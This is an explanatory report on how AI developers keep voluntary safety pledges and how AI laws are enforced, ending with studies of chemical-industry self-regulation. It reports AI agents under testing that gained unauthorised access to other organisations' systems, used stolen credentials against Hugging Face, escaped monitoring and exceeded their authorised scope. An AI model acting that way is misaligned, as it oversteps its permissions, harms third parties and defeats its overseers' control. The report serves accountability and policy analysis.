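Anthropic keeps the earlier text of some documents available but not others. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at breaking Anthropic's safeguards as all the outsiders it rewards for trying. Anthropic reported completing it on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and anybody can compare that claim with the original goal. But Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it uses to meet legal requirements. The current version has a changelog, but readers can't check it against the earlier versions.

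Scorecards have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest mark of the twelve companies, but the policy they graded still contained the promise to pause.

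## Promises tested by events in 2025 and 2026

A company can leave a promise unchanged and still break it. Most promises are easy to keep until they delay a product or expose something embarrassing, so the cases where keeping one was hard are especially informative. Critics have accused xAI, Google and the signatories of an election accord of breaking theirs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back work they could have continued, and both promised to give outside evaluators access.

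### xAI's deadlines

At Seoul, xAI and the other signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. xAI released a draft that month. On 19 February the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most signatories, including xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. But in March METR listed xAI among the companies with published policies.

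Both judgements are defensible, because the companies didn't specify at Seoul whether a draft would count. They promised to publish a framework, and xAI did, but the framework was supposed to demonstrate how they had achieved responsible development. A draft that the company hasn't yet adopted can hardly do that. The Midas Project also expected more than publication, since it criticised Meta, which had published a framework.

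xAI's next promise was much clearer. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reports that the company set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it. That was a promise about one document and one date, and xAI broke it. Writing a policy costs a developer far less than holding back a model, so missing this deadline is a bad sign for xAI's more expensive promises.

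xAI (2026) has since issued a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. By then California's SB 53 required large developers to publish one, so the new version is weak evidence that the Seoul promise eventually worked.

### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually describes its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported this on 9 April in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. According to TIME, Google published a short card 22 days after the release and a 17-page version 34 days after it. In the longer version, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

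Google first explained that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it launched the production version. But Google had made the model available days earlier to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians wrote to the head of Google DeepMind, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (PauseAI UK, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). They argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls the release. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers, including government agencies, with the dates of the tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public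 commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The parliamentarians are right about the word "deployed", but that doesn't settle whether Google broke its promises. The table compares three of the Seoul commitments with what Google did.

| Commitment | What Google did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a model | Says it tested the model before release | No evidence of a breach |
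| Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | Published a short card after 22 days and a detailed one after 34 | Late by any ordinary standard, but the commitment has no deadline |
| Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess risks | Named some of the testers about five months after release, in answer to TIME | Probably broken until then |

The critics' case is strongest on the third commitment. A journalist had earlier asked Google whether it had shared the model with governments for testing, and Google did not answer. Answering would have honoured the commitment, even if the answer was that no government had taken part.

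Google also told TIME that it gave the model to the AI Security Institute only after releasing it. This may not breach the text in AGORA's copy, though it sounds like the most serious lapse because tests after a release can't prevent that release. The companies promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and they defined a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Google, that is the United States, even though DeepMind is based in London.

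Fortune (2025) describes one of the 2023 White House commitments as a promise to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Google would struggle to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside that description, because it advertised that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". But this promise had no deadline either.

Other developers have used similar gaps. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. The company had never signed the White House commitments, but it had made the Seoul promise on public reporting.

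The theory of reputation implies that companies will keep promises this easy to check. Journalists noticed the missing card within about two weeks, so Google must have known it would be caught. It may have expected the embarrassment to hurt it less than delaying the model for several weeks. More charitably, Google may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up. In that case the public lost the chance to judge the model at its release, but the model was no more dangerous.

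### The Munich accord on elections

Twenty companies made a broader set of promises at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The number of signatories later rose to 27. The accord covers AI-generated audio, video and images that fake candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote.

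The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists eight commitments. The companies promised to develop protective technology, assess their models, seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms, seek to address it "appropriately", and strengthen defences across the industry. They also promised to tell the public what they were doing, engage with civil society, and support public education. A promise to "seek" to do something is almost impossible to break, because a platform that looked for fake videos and missed nearly all of them would still have kept it.

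A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, assessed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The companies had three chances to report what they had done. When Senator Mark Warner asked in May 2024, 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website that September, and twelve answered the Brennan Center's request in December. Only six, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times. The companies that responded covered only about two-thirds of the commitments on average.

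The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and accepts what the companies wrote as true. The ratings therefore depend heavily on how much detail a company gave. For the same conduct on its public education promise, Google got "partly met" based on a general sentence about media literacy on the accord's website, but "met" based on its letter to Warner, which mentioned €25 million for education programmes and support for a fact-checking fund.

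Companies that had submitted no report received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. A missing report is weak evidence about whether a company looked for fake videos, but good evidence that it broke its promise to be transparent. For most of the other commitments, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they kept their word. The Brennan Center blames the design of the accord, which had no agreed measures of progress, no independent audit and no civil society groups among its participants.

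The Brennan Center also acknowledges that there is no direct proof that AI disinformation swung a major election in 2024. The signatories can't take credit for this unless they show that their precautions stopped such disinformation.

### The pauses of 2026

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, describe how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Both companies then held back some of their work:

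- In August OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
- In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models whenever they used tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.
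- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.
- Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These decisions delayed the companies, but a pause is evidence that promises work only if a promise helped to cause it. At Seoul, the companies had promised to continue developing and deploying models only if they judged that the remaining risks would stay below their own thresholds. OpenAI's pauses are consistent with that promise, but a company with no safety policy might also have paused after its product broke into somebody else's computers.

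The order of events helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. OpenAI announced the August pause after the incidents had become public, so the incidents and the pressure that followed are enough to explain it. The same is true of the September pause, which came after further incidents and while politicians and the press were paying close attention. The prior commitment would be the best explanation if OpenAI had stopped training before outsiders knew of a problem and had named the rule that required it to stop.

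The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the value of commitments, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public could use the model, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure. However, OpenAI might have made the same decision without having signed any commitments, because a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and releasing one after the summer's events would have been commercially and legally reckless.

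Anthropic had removed its unconditional promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, so that promise can't explain its restraint in August. Its conduct shows that a company can pause without a written duty to do so, though Anthropic paused only some training, and only for a few weeks. Halting outside evaluations reduced the risk of another incident, but it also suspended some of the testing that Anthropic had promised at the White House and in Seoul.

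OpenAI had a legal reason for caution too. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI on this kind of safety decision when the company restructured. The group argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for how it handled the incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, which suggests the legal risk was real. But Anthropic, which those commitments did not cover, also held back work that summer, so the incidents more likely explain both companies' caution.

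OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though rivals were close behind. The prediction that competition will stop developers from doing this is therefore too strong, at least when a recent incident has made the danger obvious. Only a similar decision in a year without such an incident would show that a promise alone can lead a developer to hold back a model.

### Letting evaluators in

Outside evaluators usually test a model by giving it questions or tasks and studying its responses. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can also examine how staff train the model and respond to problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to giving such evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to do the same.

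No earlier pledge required this. It came soon after the incidents and after researchers had left Anthropic with public warnings, and Altman also had a rival's offer to match. Executives from both companies signed the White House Accord more than two weeks later, so neither company was following it, and it required only an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator drew criticism. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the company chose Accenture, a consultancy that it pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

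The agreement with the nonprofit METR is much closer to what Amodei promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

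Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Public attention may have helped METR get these terms. Judging by the terms announced in October, Anthropic has kept the main part of its promise with one evaluator. It will take years to know whether the access is permanent.

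OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four evaluators. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic. The details for OpenAI come mainly from the agreements that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Some information off limits; narrow redactions |
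| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on staff interviews |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment not yet agreed |
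| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's access to OpenAI falls far short of an employee's, as the rules on interviews show. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If an approved engineer tells Apollo that the company ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.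 This protection is useful, but readers would learn only that something was missing.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

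OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Short assessments of selected topics fall short of employee-level access, though employees presumably can't see everything either. The company may still keep the promise, since it describes these agreements as a first phase. But according to thezvi, OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. While welcoming the work itself, thezvi takes this as a sign of retreat. OpenAI can claim to have kept its word if it measures itself against the Accord's weaker text.

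The lawsuit probably doesn't explain the agreements, although California filed it at about the same time. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Public pressure and the earlier promises are better explanations.

Staff at OpenAI judged the company by Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, wrote that he had asked colleagues why outside evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly committed to providing it. He said nobody had a good answer. OpenAI dismissed him and two others in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and one of the others believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. His dismissal may make other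 employees hesitate to raise the promise.

Even full access would not let evaluators stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders can only look and warn. Evaluators may also have conflicts of interest, and NPR describes their relationship with the developers as lopsided. A remedy that the Brennan Center suggested for future election accords would also suit evaluators. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a board of independent experts would supervise the auditors.

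### Broken promises that nobody hears about

xAI's missed deadline proves that a company can break an exact promise, and METR's desks at Anthropic are good evidence that a promise can lead a company to do something it had not done before. Neither case shows how often companies keep their promises, because the cases that become public are not a fair sample.

Suppose 100 promises fall due and companies keep 90. Journalists report eight of the ten broken promises, because a breach is news, but only four of the 90 kept. A reader who sees these twelve cases might conclude that companies break two promises in three, when in this example they break one in ten.

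The public record can also make companies look better than they are, if they mostly break promises in ways outsiders cannot see. Outsiders could see that Google had published no model card, but they could not have seen a company give too many employees access to its model weights. Companies also announce their pauses, but are unlikely to announce that they considered a pause and decided against it.

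Even among visible cases, chance affects which ones get attention. Sixty British parliamentarians wrote to Google DeepMind, but they might not have done so if its offices had been in another country. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies and had focused on Google because it was close by.

To calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know about the uneventful decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how many important decisions they recorded, how many were challenged, and how many they changed or stopped as a result. They would also accept an honest statement that a company has never stopped anything. Because the companies would produce these figures themselves, an embedded evaluator would have to check them against internal records.

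## How far binding AI rules are obeyed

There is evidence that companies neglect voluntary promises, but they might not obey a law either. New York City has had an AI law in force since July 2023, and California and the European Union began enforcing theirs against AI developers in 2026. The record of compliance with these laws is short, but it is already a more realistic benchmark for the pledges than perfect compliance.

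### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use this software only if someone has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains.

Few employers appeared to do this. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the documents at 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 of them, just under 5%, and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

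Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Suppose a retailer's software scores 2,000 applicants and a recruiter interviews 50 of them. If she gives the score and the CV equal weight, the retailer can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

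An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, using an exempt tool, or using no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The compliance rate would be 6% if 300 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 90% if only 20 did.

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. No similar rate can be calculated for the New York law, because nobody knows which employers had a duty to publish. The Seoul figure therefore doesn't show that companies keep pledges better than they obey laws. The New York law would be much easier to enforce if employers had to file a short statement explaining why a tool was exempt.

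Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. An unflattering audit gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and an employer that publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't use AI. The law doesn't forbid using a tool that does badly in its audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. Audits may also vary in quality, because the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

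The city's named regulator is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches that the department had missed, while the department itself had found one.

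Those breaches are potential, not proven, but the gap is too wide to blame on a few borderline cases. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that it did little checking on its own initiative and handled complaints inconsistently. A complaints system was always going to be weak here, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

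The penalties are also small. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days would owe at most $149,000. If it had a 6% chance of being caught, roughly the department's success rate in the Comptroller's review, the expected fine would be about $9,000. A large employer could easily decide that the fine is cheaper than an audit and the lawsuits that might follow.

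### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

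The Commission's AI Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

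That second group is the best available evidence on compliance, and it suggests that many companies had ignored a fairly simple duty to publish. We can't calculate a compliance rate from it because the Commission hasn't said how many companies have the duty. Some of the 30 may not be late, since providers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

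In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins by their AI agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how each developer had since changed its risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both developers had replied by 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any order or fine under the general-purpose rules by then.

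The Commission may also have trouble winning a case. The AI Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and the incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. Both companies also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so officials can compare their conduct with its detailed text on risk assessment as well as with the Act's general wording.

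The two cases also differ in how the models got internet access. OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw in the company's own software. Anthropic's model had access because of a set-up mistake at Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests. If Anthropic argues that its contractor was at fault, the Commission will have to decide how far a developer must supervise the contractors that test its models.

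The Act also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, when the Commission's guidelines on what it covers were still a draft. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, and victims can go to court themselves. The Commission's first step that day was to ask Apple, Google and Meta, under the older Digital Services Act, how they keep such apps off their services.

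### California's AI law and the case against OpenAI

California's SB 53 has applied to large developers since 1 January 2026, and at least some of them have obeyed its simplest duty, to publish a safety framework. xAI, which missed its own deadline for a final framework in 2025, had one in force by mid-2026. Anthropic keeps a separate framework to meet legal requirements. The law hasn't yet made companies more open about changes to their frameworks, judging by the share they left unannounced.

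Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often they do, because the first anonymised public summary isn't due until 2027.

California's AI safety law failed an early test in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to trigger the reporting duty. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of such a catastrophe. The agents used stolen credentials to get into another company's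 servers, but they didn't physically hurt anyone.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for this gap. Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the attack anyway. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. On the first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta relies on two much older laws and does not cite SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other covers public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public.

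The deception claim directly tests whether a company's safety promises can bind it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's alleged statements were mostly about what it was doing at the time, and such statements are easier to prove false than a promise to prioritise safety. If the claim succeeds, developers will have a strong reason to check that their public statements are true, though some may make fewer of them.

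The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a state could bring a similar claim against a developer that had never said anything about safety. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up profits from the risky practices.

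None of this is proven. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the state has singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. Being singled out is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it isn't a defence to the charge of misleading customers.

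The investigation has already produced information that the voluntary system had not. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control, and some cases may have been trivial. A legal power to demand documents also doesn't seem to guarantee that a company will hand them over quickly. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

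### The Federal Trade Commission and New York State

The FTC is also using its general powers over business conduct. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported the same. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. If the FTC finds that a company deceived its customers, it usually can't fine the company for a first offence. It gets an order against the conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks the order.

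New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Why some rules worked better than others

The table covers the laws that officials had used, or could have used, against AI companies and employers by early December 2026.

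| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | City consumer and worker department | $1,500 per violation, counted daily | One breach found among 32 companies, against the Comptroller's 17 potential ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information; no order or fine announced |
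| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Frameworks published; no penalty announced |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and other public lawyers | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Suit against OpenAI under way |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |

Naming a regulator is clearly not enough to get rules obeyed. New York City had one from the start, but it mostly waited for complaints and relied on what employers chose to post. The AI Office instead searched for companies that had published nothing, and within a month of getting its powers it had written to more than 30 of them. It is too early to say whether they will now publish.

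All three AI laws have had problems with unclear or narrow scope. New York employers can decide that the law doesn't cover their software, California's reporting duty didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers can argue that the EU's rules don't apply to a model that is still being tested. In each case a company can comply fully with the law and still do what the public thought it regulated. Pledges have the same weakness, as when Google called a release "experimental", but a company that interprets a law too much in its own favor risks having a court disagree.

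The size of the penalty probably matters, although no one has yet paid a large one under these laws. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could gain $100 million by skipping a safety measure. The AI Act's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the developer should comply if it sees more than a one in six chance of paying that much. Under SB 53, a single violation would cost it at most $1 million. Skipping the measure would still be profitable even if the state was certain to catch it, unless a court counted at least 100 violations or the bad publicity cost the company far more than the fine.

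Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and the Commission has political reasons for caution. Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If companies expect the Commission to back down, the deterrent is much smaller than 3% of turnover.

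### What the rules cost

The clearest delays so far have been to AI rules rather than to products. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Opponents of regulation argue that it slows products down, burdens companies and goes out of date, but OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in the summer of 2026 without a regulator's order, after their own agents had caused harm.

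The evidence that companies dislike disclosure is stronger than the evidence that it seriously harms them. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose what data they train on. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Competitors might well learn something valuable from a detailed list of datasets. But xAI wants the law struck down, and its claim is weak without evidence of actual losses.

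Poor enforcement also makes the burden unfair. A New York employer that pays for an audit and publishes it, as Local Law 144 requires, bears a cost that its less careful competitors avoid. Voluntary programmes have the same free-rider problem, and a law solves it only if someone enforces it.

OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 weakens the argument that the law is too heavy a burden. The company made the request to California on 22 August 2026 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing for attempts to get around other organisations' security, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. A year earlier it had warned the governor about the cost of differing state rules. The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed the attack, when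 it had an obvious interest in looking responsible, but it may also have been sincere. If OpenAI was going to pay for this monitoring anyway, it would want its rivals to pay for it too.

The same request is weak evidence that AI laws quickly go out of date, although California's had applied for less than eight months. SB 53 already required developers to assess the risk that a model used inside the company would evade oversight, so lawmakers could foresee the danger involved in the attack. They chose to set the threshold for reporting an incident very high, and could lower it without any new understanding of the technology.

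General laws have lasted better in this case. The nuisance provision that Bonta cites dates from 1872, and he could use it against a swarm of AI agents without waiting for an amendment. But a developer can't easily tell in advance what a court will consider a nuisance. A specific rule lists which tests the developer must run and which incidents it must report, but somebody has to keep the list current.

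## What controlled studies of other industries found

Nobody has yet compared AI companies that signed a pledge with similar companies that didn't, both before and after signing. Economists have made such comparisons for factories. The American chemical industry is the best-studied case, because since 1987 its plants have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. These figures, known as the Toxics Release Inventory, cover both members and non-members of voluntary programmes and start before most of the programmes did. Researchers can therefore try to measure a programme's effect on releases, not just whether its members complied.

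### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, set up Responsible Care in 1989, after the accident at Bhopal. During the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Every member had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices.

Like AI safety frameworks, the codes let each company set its own targets. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could achieve the required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for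 falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, rising to 160 by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The researchers first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would be expected to emit that year:

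relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A large plant making a dirty product could therefore score well if it polluted less than similar plants.

Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join, as were large firms, well-known firms and firms in more polluting branches. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that had nothing to do with membership.

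The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm before and after it joined or left, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Few firms did either during the study, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

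The programme may also have influenced firms that never joined. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for the fact that firms choose whether to join, the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects whether a firm joins but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study.

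Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. If local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company has more reason to join Responsible Care. If it joins, its membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, even though nobody has pressed Dow to clean up that plant. Changes in pollution at the Louisiana plant can then help researchers study the effect of membership.

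With this method, plants owned by members polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership apparently delayed progress by about four years.

The method fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana in some other way. If Dow copied cleaner equipment from one plant to the other, Responsible Care would look better than it was, so copying can't explain the bad result. But Dow might also have moved dirty production to Louisiana, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

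The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the working paper, which covers 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution on average, and a 7–9% rise in air pollution relative to plant size under some of their assumptions. Neither version contains evidence that membership reduced pollution on average, a safer conclusion than any exact estimate of harm.

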